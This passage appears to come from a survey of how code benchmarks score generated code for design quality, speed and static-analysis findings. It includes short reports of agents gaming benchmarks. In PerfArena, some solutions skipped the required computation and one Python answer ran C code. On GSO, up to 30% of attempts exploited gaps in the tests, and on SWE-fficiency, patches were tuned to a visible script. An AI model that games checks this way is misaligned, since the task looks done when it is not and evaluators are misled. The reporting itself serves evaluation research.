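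Another tool, mutagent, uses a language model to adapt the tests to a patch, for example when the agent has chosen a different function name from the one in the reference solution. This could have allowed correct patches to pass in the Pylint task that OpenAI criticised. However, the model might change the tests too much and let a wrong patch pass.

Language models also judge qualities that tests can't measure, such as readability, by comparing the patch with the maintainer's written instructions. The research on static analysis and readability shows that such judges can be unreliable.

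Each task's author looked for weak criteria by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writing a valid but unusual solution to see whether it would fail. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower rate of false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro. Elsewhere they use the same 81% for all grading errors, so it is unclear what the figure covers.

### A working patch that invites a later fault

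One FrontierCode task, from the C++ project jsonschema, shows how code can behave correctly and still fail a review. The agent had to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the text to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. The agent then had to use the function in the many places where the project printed a warning.

Some warnings run over several lines. In C++, `<<` sends text to an output channel, and `std::cerr` is the name for standard error. The code below is a simplified version of the two ways of printing such a warning:

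```cpp
// What the maintainer's criterion requires
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
              << "Other files may rely on them.\n";

// What Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr     << "Other files may rely on them.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so a test of the program's output can't distinguish them. The second version works only as long as `LOG_WARNING()` writes to standard error. If a developer later changes the function to write to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The developer would then have to find and edit every such warning, which the new function was meant to make unnecessary.

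The criterion is blocking, so this fault alone reduces a patch's score to zero. That may be too severe, because the task was to use the function wherever the code printed a message starting with "warning:", and an agent could reasonably think this excluded the message's later lines. Another maintainer might have merged the patch and mentioned the problem in a comment.

The example isolates one fault more clearly than any overall score, because the two versions differ only in that fault. It does not measure the harm, because the later change is hypothetical. The fault is probably best described as an ordinary design error, since every function in the code exists and the program does what it should.

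### Scores and versions

FrontierCode has three overlapping sets of tasks, and scores differ so much between them that a score means little unless the set is named. In the first results, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, which works out to about 87% on the easiest 50.

Opus 4.8 also scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The difference between this score and its FrontierCode score does not measure how much working code is badly written, because the benchmarks use different tasks and a FrontierCode patch can score zero for a wrong answer as well as for poor design.

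According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives a score of zero to an agent that looks up the solution on the internet. Agents may still use the internet for legitimate purposes.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, describes a harder benchmark. It draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those of version 1.1. Cognition also added tasks on security and speed. The same models scored lower on the new version, and some fell much further than others:

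| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

Scores from different versions therefore cannot be compared, and no fixed adjustment would convert one into the other. Comparing Kimi K3's 44.2% on version 1.1 with Opus 5.5's 45.5% on version 2.0 would make the models look almost equal.

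Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026, scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the highest score in the comparison published in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%, and the earlier Fable 5.1 scored 32.4%. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on, which pass many cybersecurity requests to a less capable model. This may have lowered its score, since some of the tasks are security patches.

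A score of 49.1% leaves much room for improvement, but it does not mean that half of the model's patches contain faulty functions. The model lost some of the points on non-blocking criteria and some on what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if a task describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

OpenAI, by contrast, treated tests for unmentioned problems as a flaw when it audited SWE-bench Verified. Cognition defends such tests by arguing that a careful agent can infer these requirements from the instructions and the existing code. That is a fair demand if the second bug is easy to find, but not if only the maintainer would know that it matters.

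Outsiders can't easily check which of these is the case, because Cognition keeps the tasks private. This reduces the risk of contamination, but it also prevents other researchers from inspecting the criteria, testing the language models that act as judges, or asking a second group of maintainers whether they agree. A second group might well choose different blocking criteria, since METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

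Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells a coding agent and designs the benchmark that ranks such agents. The scores on Epoch AI's page come from Cognition's leaderboard, so they are not an independent check. Anthropic's comparison gives Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra exactly the scores that Cognition published, so these are probably the same measurements.

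## Timing generated code

A test suite usually checks only a program's answers, so a slow but correct program passes unless it exceeds a time limit. To measure speed, researchers take programs that have passed their tests, run them on larger inputs and compare their running times with those of other programs. Like a pass rate, the result normally describes the whole program and not the effect of one fault in it.

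### How a slow program passes its tests

Both functions below find the smallest gap between any two numbers in a list, and they give the same answer for every list of two or more numbers:

```python
def smallest_gap_pairs(numbers):
    best = float("inf")
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        for j in range(i):
            best = min(best, abs(numbers[i] - numbers[j]))
    return best

def smallest_gap_sorted(numbers):
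    s = sorted(numbers)
    return min(b - a for a, b in zip(s, s[1:]))
```

The first function compares every pair, so its work grows roughly with n², where n is the length of the list. The second sorts the list, which puts the closest numbers next to each other, and then compares only neighbours. Sorting takes about n log n steps, where log is the logarithm to base 2. The first function therefore needs about n² / (n log n) = n / log n times as many steps. The times in this table assume a computer that does 100 million steps a second:

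| Length of list | n² steps | n log n steps | Ratio | Time for n² | Time for n log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 33 | 3 | 0.000001 s | 0.0000003 s |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 s | 0.0001 s |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 | 2.8 hours | 0.2 s |

The step counts are rough, but more exact counts would show the same pattern. A test with ten numbers cannot reveal that the algorithm is slow. Even with 1,000 numbers the function finishes in a hundredth of a second, but with a million it is too slow to be useful.

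Even with a good algorithm, a program can repeat work, for example by sorting the same list on every pass through a loop, or use too much memory. A Python program that stores ten million squares in a list before adding them up needs around 400 megabytes, while one that adds each square to a running total needs almost none. Heavy memory use can slow a program down or, on a machine with little memory, crash it.

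*EFFIBENCH-X* (Qing, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classified the causes of slowness in code written by three models. For GPT-4o, the most common cause was a poor algorithm (37.1%), followed by redundant computation (22.9%). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, redundant computation (29.5%), clumsy implementation (29.0%) and poor algorithms (28.0%) were about equally common. Unsuitable data structures accounted for only 6% to 8% for each model.

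Correct programs often waste only a little running time. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation*, used additional models to speed up correct programs. Running time fell for about 75% of the solved problems, but the average speedup was only 1.18 times.

### Measures of speed and memory

The simplest measure is the ratio of running times:

slowdown = T_model / T_reference

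A generated program that takes 6 seconds when the reference solution takes 2 has a slowdown of 3. The ratio is meaningless for wrong programs, because a function that immediately returns the wrong answer is very fast. Each benchmark therefore needs a rule for scoring wrong programs, and the choice of rule can affect the result as much as the timing does.

EffiBench-X turns the ratio upside down and caps it:

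score = min(T_reference / T_model, 1), or 0 if the program fails a test

The benchmark averages this score over all tasks. A program that takes twice as long as the reference scores 0.5. A program that matches the reference's speed scores 1, and so does one that is twice as fast.

Kadam describes three other measures. Mercury, a benchmark built from LeetCode programming exercises, has a score called Beyond, which weights each pass by how fast the program is compared with human solutions:

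Beyond = (1/N) × Σ cᵢ × pᵢ

Here N is the number of tasks, cᵢ is 1 if the program for task i is correct and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is its speed percentile, from 0 for the slowest to 1 for the fastest. A correct program at the 80th percentile adds 0.8, and a wrong one adds nothing.

ENAMEL's eff@k extends pass@k. Each of n answers to a task gets an efficiency score measured against an expert's program, with 0 for a wrong answer, and eff@k is the expected best score among k of them. If e₁ is the lowest score and eₙ the highest, the formula is:

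eff@k = Σ eᵣ × C(r − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), for r from k to n

C(r − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k answers so that eᵣ is the best score. Suppose four answers score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Then eff@1 is their average, 0.4, and eff@2 is (1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.9) / 6 = 0.65. Pass@2 is 1 because any two of the answers include a correct one.

EvalPerf counts the instructions that the processor executes and ranks a program against groups of reference solutions. Instruction counts are much steadier than times. Kadam cites measurements in which running time varied by 12% from one run to the next and instruction counts by 0.03%. The two are related as follows:

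time = instructions × cycles per instruction / clock rate

A program with fewer instructions can still take longer to run, because the processor uses more cycles per instruction when it has to wait for data from memory. In about half the cases Kadam tested, techniques meant to make code more efficient reduced the running time without reducing the instruction count. An instruction count also doesn't measure correctness, so incorrect programs have to be removed first.

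EffiBench-X records a program's peak memory use, which determines whether the program fits on a given machine, and its memory use added up over the whole run. On the second measure, a program that holds a large list for a minute scores worse than one that holds it for a second.

### What EffiBench-X's 62% means

Qing and colleagues collected 623 programming-contest problems, choosing mostly ones released after October 2023 to limit contamination, and had 26 models solve them in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Ruby and Go. They used the fastest human solution they could find as the reference. When a language had none, they had a model translate one from another language. The best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 62.21% on execution time, which they describe as about 62% of human efficiency.

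That description is misleading, because wrong programs score zero. Qwen3-32B solved 70.41% of the tasks, so it could not have scored above 70.41% even if every correct program had been as fast as the expert's. Dividing the score by pass@1 gives the average for correct programs alone:

| Model | pass@1 | Execution-time score | Average score of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 70.41% | 62.21% | 88% |
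| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.79% | 61.33% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.43% | 47.82% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.23% | 47.79% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 43.61% | 24.53% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 25.74% | 24.37% | 95% |

Most of the points Qwen3-32B lost were for wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same execution-time score, but Gemini solved many more tasks and its code was slower. A program that runs for more than 10 seconds also counts as failed, so the last column leaves out the slowest programs.

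The averages also differ by language. DeepSeek-R1's correct programs scored about 90% in Python and 71% in Java, by the same calculation. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. On the Python-only EffiBench, GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long as the human solutions, but that older result is now only of historical interest.

### Selection by correctness

The averages in the last column are also hard to compare, because each covers only the tasks that model solved. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model that solved barely a quarter of the tasks, appears to write the most efficient code in the table. It probably solved mostly easy tasks, where the obvious program is also fast. The other models' averages include harder tasks, for which there are more ways to write a correct but slow program.

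An invented example shows how this works. The numbers are slowdowns relative to a reference solution:

| Task | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Easy 2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Hard 1 | 2.0 | wrong |
| Hard 2 | 3.0 | wrong |
| Average over solved tasks | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Average over tasks both solved | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The strong model is faster on every task that both models solved, but its average over all its solved tasks is worse because it also solved the two hard ones. Comparing the models only on tasks that both solved fixes this. Giving wrong programs a score of zero would also put the strong model ahead here, but the score would then mix speed with correctness, as EffiBench-X's score does.

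Tasks that every model solves tend to be the easier ones, so comparing run times only on those tasks leaves out the ones that only the strong model solves. The set of shared tasks also shrinks as more models are compared, which is a reason to compare models two at a time.

### PerfArena

Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026), in *PerfArena*, used such paired comparisons in a study whose measurements ended in November 2026. They asked 13 models for one program per problem in each of seven languages: C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and TypeScript. The problems came from two collections:

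- 99 LeetCode problems;
- 10 programs from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a long-standing set of heavy computations such as simulating the motion of planets.

Many LeetCode problems require too little computation to show a difference between fast and slow code. The researchers therefore started with 1,973 problems and dropped those that typical users' programs solved in less than 10 milliseconds, or on which fast and slow programs differed by less than 10 milliseconds. From the rest, they kept the problems with the largest ratio of slow to fast running times, 33 at each of three difficulty levels.

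A single call to a LeetCode solution may take only microseconds, so the software calls each solution repeatedly for about a second and a half. It ignores the first 30% of that period as a warm-up and divides the remaining time by the number of calls. It repeats the whole measurement seven times. For the heavier programs, it times complete runs.

Whenever two models have both solved the same problem in the same language, the faster program wins. Differences within the measurement noise, 1.7% for LeetCode problems and 3.7% for the others, count as ties. A statistical model then gives each language model a strength, such that the chance of A beating B is:

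P(A beats B) = strength_A / (strength_A + strength_B)

The table lists seven of the 13 models, with each model's average chance of beating another model on running time and its pass@1.

| Model | LeetCode: pass@1 | LeetCode: chance of winning | Heavy programs: pass@1 | Heavy programs: chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.7% | 62% | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 58% | 97.1% | 63% |
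| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 56% | 98.6% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 98.0% | 53% | 97.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.5% | 47% | 34.3% | 31% |
| Grok 4.6 | 98.4% | 39% | 90.0% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.1% | 39% | 78.6% | 29% |

GPT-6 Astra was the only model that was never significantly beaten on running time, energy or memory in either collection. On shared problems, the other models' programs took on average 1.14 to 1.61 times as long as Astra's in the LeetCode collection and 1.20 to 3.61 times as long in the collection of heavy programs. However, Claude Opus 5.5 came first in Python and PHP on the LeetCode problems.

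Correctness predicted speed poorly. Grok 4.6 solved 98.4% of the LeetCode tasks but wrote the slowest code, and the correlation between pass@1 and speed was not statistically significant in either collection. In October 2026, Kadam likewise found that efficiency does not rise with model capability.

Energy use closely followed running time because the processor drew nearly the same power whichever program it ran. On LeetCode problems, peak memory barely differed between the models' programs, probably because the language runtime used most of it.

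PerfArena's reference solution for each problem is the fastest correct program that any of the 13 models wrote. Even Astra's LeetCode programs took 1.73 times as long as the reference solutions on average, so no model reliably found the fastest approach in one attempt. Because the reference solutions include no human code, the results do not show how these models compare with expert programmers.

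The same data contain a real case of selection. GPT-5.4 mini's programs took 1.90 times as long as the reference, 10% more than Astra's 1.73, but on the problems both models solved, they took 23% longer than Astra's. For both results to hold, Astra's average on the shared problems must have been about 1.54, so Astra's code must also have been slower relative to the reference on the problems GPT-5.4 mini failed. GPT-5.4 mini solved 99% of the easy problems but 73% of the hard ones.

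Even with paired comparison, the statistical test could not separate GPT-5.4 mini from Astra on the heavy programs, because GPT-5.4 mini produced only 24 correct answers out of 70. Rua and colleagues formally list GPT-5.4 mini among the tied leaders, although it had a 31% chance of winning.

### Speeding up whole projects

Writing a fast function is easier than finding out why a large project is slow. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has 102 tasks, built from changes that human experts made to speed up 10 open-source projects. An agent gets the code from before the change and a slow script, and has to edit the code so that the script runs faster with the same results. About 60% of the tasks require edits in languages other than Python.

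A patch counts as a success only if it is correct and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speed. Wrong patches and correct but slower ones both score zero. If a task has several performance tests, GSO combines the speedups s₁ to sₙ with a harmonic mean:

S = n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ)

When a patch's score is the harmonic mean of its speedups across tests, a large speedup on one test cannot make up for a large slowdown on another. For example, if a patch makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower, the harmonic mean is 0.2, a slowdown, while the more common geometric mean is 10, a speedup.

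In 2025 the best models succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tasks. By April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 41.18%, according to *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three benchmarks of this kind.

Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, collected 498 similar tasks from nine Python projects, including the data libraries NumPy and pandas. The score for a task is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's, so an agent that achieves 1.2 times where the expert achieved 5 times scores 0.24. A patch that fails the project's tests counts as a speedup of 1 (no change), so on the same task it scores 1/5 = 0.2, which is more than a correct patch that makes the program slower would score.

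The benchmark also combines task scores with a harmonic mean, and the best of 15 models, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 0.225. Ma and colleagues summarise this as less than 0.23 times the expert speedup, but a harmonic mean is very sensitive to the lowest scores. An agent that matches the expert on 99 tasks, scoring 1 on each, and scores 0.01 on the hundredth gets 100 / (99 + 100) ≈ 0.50.

In their audit, Chen and colleagues also recalculated the results task by task, using public submissions up to April 2026:

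| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency score | Median task score | Tasks faster than the expert, of 498 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.18% | 0.155 | 1.006 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.45% | 0.148 | 1.004 | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.47% | 0.225 | 0.986 | 212 |
| GPT-5 | 6.86% | 0.157 | 0.950 | 228 |

The median patch from the best agents was about as fast as the expert's, even with failed patches included. The official scores are low because of a few tasks with very low scores. One task with a score of 0.00134 has a third of the weight in Claude Opus 4.5's result. If the agent had matched the expert on that task alone, its overall score would have risen from 0.225 to about 0.34.

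The harmonic mean also affects how the models rank. GPT-5 ranked second of eight on SWE-fficiency and seventh on GSO. When the audit limited how much one task could lower a model's score, six of the eight models changed rank on SWE-fficiency.

Pooling the submissions gives the best evidence that agents can equal expert code. Of the 450 tasks with stable timings, 384 (85.3%) had at least one submission out of ten that was as fast as the expert's patch, and 449 had at least one that was faster than the original code. The 85.3% figure is optimistic because it is based on the best of ten attempts, chosen with hindsight. On the other 66 tasks, the best attempt typically reached 85% to 88% of the expert's speedup.

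The expert is also easier to beat on SWE-fficiency than on GSO. *PerfAgent* (2026) points out that SWE-fficiency times the same script it gives the agent, whereas GSO has hidden performance tests. An agent can tune its patch to a script it can see, and Ma and colleagues observed that agents tend to make small edits that suit one input and are harder to maintain.

Newer agents have done well at speeding up existing programs. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 agents up to eight hours each to speed up 32 scientific applications. Of the 512 resulting programs, 472 were correct. The score is the average share of running time saved, counting wrong programs and those no faster as zero. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 67.4%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.4%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 47.2%. Astra's lead in PerfArena evidently does not extend to this kind of work, although the agents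 also ran in different software.

GPT-6.1 Terra was correct on all 32 tasks but scored 37.9%, while Kimi K3 was correct on 28 and scored 42.5%. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that optimise code over many steps. The code was correct in 94.3% of steps, and most steps that missed full credit did so because the code was slower than the reference solution.

### Hardware, references and shortcuts

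A program's running time can vary on the same machine because other processes compete for the processor or because the processor's clock speed changes. Rua and colleagues first tried to use the times that LeetCode's website reports. When they submitted each program five times, the slowest run typically took 26% longer than the fastest, and in the worst case 8.5 times as long. This variation was larger than the gap between many of the models, so they moved the measurements to a dedicated computer.

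Even a dedicated computer is only one kind of hardware. In their audit, Chen and colleagues ran the expert patches from three benchmarks on four types of cloud machine, three times each. In every run, 39 of GSO's 102 patches and 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498 met their benchmark's standard for a real speedup. Most of the other GSO patches were still faster than the original code, but by less than the required margin.

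The third benchmark, SWE-Perf, did much worse, with 11 of 140. Its times were steadier than those of the other two, but the median expert patch changed the running time by only 0.03%, much less than the variation of about 1.4 percentage points between repeated runs.

The meaning of a result also depends on the reference program. Suppose a generated program takes 3 seconds, the expert's 2 seconds, the best model's 1.5 seconds and the original program 12 seconds. The generated program takes 1.5 times as long as the expert's, twice as long as the best model's and a quarter as long as the original. EffiBench-X, GSO and SWE-fficiency compare with human code, PerfArena with the best model and Accelerate Bench with the original program, so their ratios are not comparable. A high score on Accelerate Bench does not show that an agent equals an expert.

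A very large speedup can be a sign that a program got around the task. One problem in PerfArena requires a program to build many tree structures in memory and print a checksum for each. Four solutions calculated the checksums from a formula without building any trees, which made them 22 to 262 times faster than any solution that built the trees. In another case, Claude Opus 5.5 answered a Python task with a program that compiled and ran C code. All of these programs printed the right output, but the researchers inspected them by hand and removed them from the ranking.

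Agents that optimise projects also exploit benchmarks. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that up to 30% of a model's attempts on GSO did so in ways that the correctness tests did not catch. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) concludes that raw speedup is an unreliable measure, partly for this reason.

In ordinary projects, performance may not be measured at all. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study in which 45.7% of 324 performance-related pull requests by agents mentioned any validation, compared with 63.6% of 83 by people.

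Timing two versions of a program that differ in only one change can isolate the effect of that change, and Accelerate Bench includes a few such comparisons. One change to a physics program made it only 1.01 times as fast on its own, but 6.4 times as fast once another change was in place. In a different program, changing only the build and runtime settings moved the speed from 0.29 to 2.12 times the original. How much one inefficiency slows a program can therefore depend on the rest of the code and on the build and runtime settings, just as the effect of fixing one bug depends on the other bugs.

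### Slow code and hallucinations

None of these benchmarks separates hallucinations from ordinary errors, so their timing results apply to generated code in general. Qing and colleagues sorted slow code by cause, but a poor algorithm or a repeated calculation can count as a hallucination or an ordinary error, depending on the definition. The only figure that links inefficiency to hallucinations is the 5.20% of hallucinated passages that annotators labelled as inefficient without timing them.

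Timing studies are also poorly suited to detecting a link between hallucinations and slow code, because they time only correct programs and most hallucinations make a program fail. Only 71 of the 1,158 hand-labelled programs that passed their tests contained a hallucination, so hallucinations could have slowed at most about 6% of the programs a benchmark would have timed. At least for the five older models that generated these programs, most slow but correct code must have had other causes.

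A hallucination that passes a short test can produce a wrong answer in a long run. In PerfArena's planet simulation, two of Grok 4.6's programs started Jupiter in the wrong position. The error was small enough to pass the correctness check, which used a short run, but it grew beyond the permitted margin over the 15 million steps of the timed run.

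## Static analysis of readability and maintainability

Few research teams can ask maintainers to review thousands of programs, so much of the evidence on how easily people can read and change generated code comes from static analysis. SonarQube analyses many languages, Pylint checks Python and ESLint checks JavaScript. All three convert source code into a tree of its functions, conditions and other parts, search the tree for patterns that break a rule, and report the line number of each violation.

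### Rules and code smells

One SonarQube rule forbids wildcard imports in Python. This program, which adds up the numbers from 1 to n, breaks the rule in its first line:

```python
from itertools import *

n = int(input())
print(sum(range(1, n + 1)))
```

The asterisk imports every public name from the `itertools` library. In a longer program, a reader could not easily tell where a name came from, and an imported function could replace another with the same name. This program never uses the library, so deleting the line would not change the output. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) reports the same flaw in a human-written solution. SonarQube rated it critical, the second-highest of four severity levels.

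SonarQube sorts its findings into bugs, security vulnerabilities and code smells. The bugs it reports are only suspected, because it analyzes the code without running it.

These groups do not separate hallucinations from ordinary errors. For example, an analyser may report an unused variable as a smell, while Liu and colleagues would count it as a hallucination if it conflicted with the rest of the code. Each finding points to a particular line, but the studies below add up the findings for whole programs and do not isolate the harm any single smell causes.

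### Complexity and size

Analysers also calculate numerical measures. The most common is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly its decision points plus one. These two functions decide whether somebody may borrow a library book, and they always give the same answer:

```python
def may_borrow_flat(member, overdue, on_loan):
    if not member:
        return False
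    if overdue:
        return False
    if on_loan >= 5:
        return False
    return True

def may_borrow_nested(member, overdue, on_loan):
    if member:
        if not overdue:
            if on_loan < 5:
                return True
    return False
```

Each function has three `if` statements, so its cyclomatic complexity is 3 + 1 = 4. In the first function, each of the four paths ends at a different `return`, so a tester needs at least four inputs to cover them all.

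Many programmers would find the second function harder to follow because they must keep three conditions in mind at once. SonarSource, the company behind SonarQube, introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to account for this. An `if` adds 1, plus 1 for every level of nesting around it. The flat function scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and the nested one 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

Other measures combine several counts. Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill (2024), in *Ghost Echoes Revealed*, give Microsoft's formula for the Maintainability Index, which runs from 0 to 100, with 100 the best:

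index = max(0, (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln L) × 100 / 171)

Here L is the number of lines, C is the cyclomatic complexity and V is the Halstead volume, which depends on how many operators and operands the code contains. Doubling the number of lines lowers the index by about 6.6 points, even if V stays the same. An extra decision point lowers it by only 0.13, so the index largely measures length. Kadam cites a study in which practically empty output scored 100% on the index and had no code smells.

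### Estimated repair time

SonarQube gives each violation an estimated repair time and adds these up to estimate a file's technical debt. It then divides the total by the time it assumes somebody needed to write the file:

debt ratio = total repair time / (0.06 days × lines of code)

A ratio of up to 5% gets an A, up to 10% a B, up to 20% a C, up to 50% a D, and anything higher an E. Suppose a 100-line file has 20 smells that each take 10 minutes to repair, or 200 minutes in total. The file is assumed to take 6 eight-hour days to write, or 2,880 minutes, so the ratio is 6.9%, a B. With 14 such smells, it would be 4.9%, an A.

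The formula assumes that a line of code takes about 29 minutes to write, whatever the line does. The repair times are also doubtful, since Borg and colleagues cite earlier studies that found them inaccurate and generally too long.

### Generated and human Python solutions

Santa Molison and colleagues used SonarQube to compare Python code by GPT-4o with human solutions. The tasks came from APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems from programming websites, with three levels of difficulty: introductory, interview and competition. The researchers obtained generated code in three ways:

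- zero-shot, where the prompt contained only the task;
- few-shot, where it also contained human solutions to the same task;
- fine-tuning, where they trained GPT-4o further on 240 tasks and tested it on 480 others.

The table gives the odds of a code smell in generated code relative to human code. A value above 1 means smells were more common in generated code.

| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
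|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.57 | 1.30 | 0.67 |
| Few-shot | 1.29 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

When the prompt contained only the task, GPT-4o's code had more smells than human code on introductory tasks and fewer on competition tasks. Adding human solutions to the prompt lowered the odds of smells at every difficulty level, and on interview tasks GPT-4o's code went from having more smells than human code to having fewer. However, only two values in the first two rows, 3.57 and 0.52, are statistically significant.

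These odds seem to compare shares of the total number of smells, rather than the chance that a program contains a smell. On introductory tasks, zero-shot programs had 50.6% of the smells SonarQube found across the four sets of programs, and human programs had 22.0%. Those shares give an odds ratio of (50.6 / 49.4) / (22.0 / 78.0) ≈ 3.6, almost exactly the published figure. If the two sets were equally large, the zero-shot programs had about 2.3 times as many smells as the human ones on introductory tasks, 1.2 times as many on interview tasks and 0.8 times as many on competition tasks.

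The sets probably differed in size. The fine-tuned model answered only 160 tasks at each level, so its share of the smells could be close to zero simply because it wrote few programs. APPS also has several human solutions per task, which may have made the human set larger than the others.

Santa Molison and colleagues ran 15 programs from each set to check correctness. All 15 human programs passed, compared with 13 few-shot, 8 zero-shot and 7 fine-tuned ones. Yet human code contained between 83% and 95% of the findings that SonarQube classed as bugs, depending on difficulty. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a low count of bugs and smells is poor evidence that a program works.

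The estimated repair times need similar caution. SonarQube's average estimate for introductory tasks was 3.75 minutes for zero-shot code and 7.20 minutes for human code. These appear to be averages per finding, so a program with many trivial smells can have a low average even if its total repair time is high.

The reason the result changes with difficulty is uncertain. The human code changes too, and a hard contest problem usually needs a longer program, which can contain more smells. The researchers also point out that people who post solutions on such websites may care more about correctness than quality.

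### Why other studies found more smells

Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025), in *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, found a less favourable result for Java. Programs by four older models had on average 63.34% more smells than the reference solutions, from 42.28% more for Falcon to 84.97% more for Codex. The gap grew as tasks became more complex, whereas in the Python study it shrank and then reversed.

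The human code used for comparison probably explains much of this difference. Paul and colleagues took their reference solutions from textbooks and highly rated answers on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. People write such solutions for others to read, whereas contest participants only need a program that passes. The same generated code could therefore look less tidy than a textbook solution but tidier than a contest entry.

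The programming language also matters. Many Java tasks involve designing classes, which can have code smells that a short Python script cannot. The gap in the Java study was larger for object-oriented topics.

Counting findings per line instead of per function can reverse a comparison of the same code. Suppose human-written functions average 20 lines and 2 findings, while generated functions average 10 lines and 1.5 findings. The generated functions have fewer findings each, but they have 150 per 1,000 lines, compared with 100 for the human-written ones.

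*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from open-source projects with versions that older models by OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba wrote from the functions' docstrings. The generated functions had roughly half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity of the human ones. After the researchers accounted for size, the complexity measures added little information.

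The shorter functions are not necessarily better. A docstring rarely mentions every special case that a function in a mature project handles, so some generated versions may be short because they do less. Human code had more of the problems typical of old projects, while generated code had more repetitive problems, such as unused parameters.

Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks, and their analysers reported defects in about two thirds of its answers. They had chosen tasks that tended to produce such findings, so the rate for ordinary tasks is probably lower.

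Finally, each analyser has its own rules. Kadam cites a study of security analysers in which Bandit flagged between 28% and 46% of a set of generated programs, while CodeQL flagged between 9.1% and 17% of the same code. A gap that large between two tools could easily hide a difference between human and generated code. The choice of measure could also make the two look different when they are similar. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026), which scored readability instead of counting smells, found human and generated code about equally readable.

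### What 628 studies measured

Kadam's review covers 628 studies published between July 2021 and October 2026. The studies tested ways to make models write better code, such as adding instructions to the prompt or having the model revise its work. Of these, 335 targeted efficiency, 182 targeted security and 130 targeted readability or maintainability, and some targeted more than one.

Most of the studies (526) measured correctness, but the 70 mentioned earlier that measured a quality beyond their target make up only 11%.

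Kadam, the only author, disclosed that language models did much of the selection. Claude Opus 5.5 screened 6,942 titles and abstracts, judged most of the full texts and extracted the data, and Kadam then reviewed its decisions. An engineer who had not seen those decisions repeated a sample of them and agreed with the model on 91.4% of the titles and abstracts and 80.1% of the full texts. Kadam could not obtain the full text of 687 of the 1,777 reports sought. Selection errors and the missing reports could change the count of 70, but their effect would have to be very large to make it a majority.

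### Ten techniques under equal conditions

Kadam also tested ten techniques, mainly on four models: Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4. A technique that calls a model four times has an unfair advantage over a single answer, because a developer could also generate four answers and keep the best. Kadam therefore compared each technique with a "best-of-n" method that used the same number of calls. This method discarded answers that failed the example tests in the prompt, then chose the remaining answer with the fewest analyser findings, weighted by importance.

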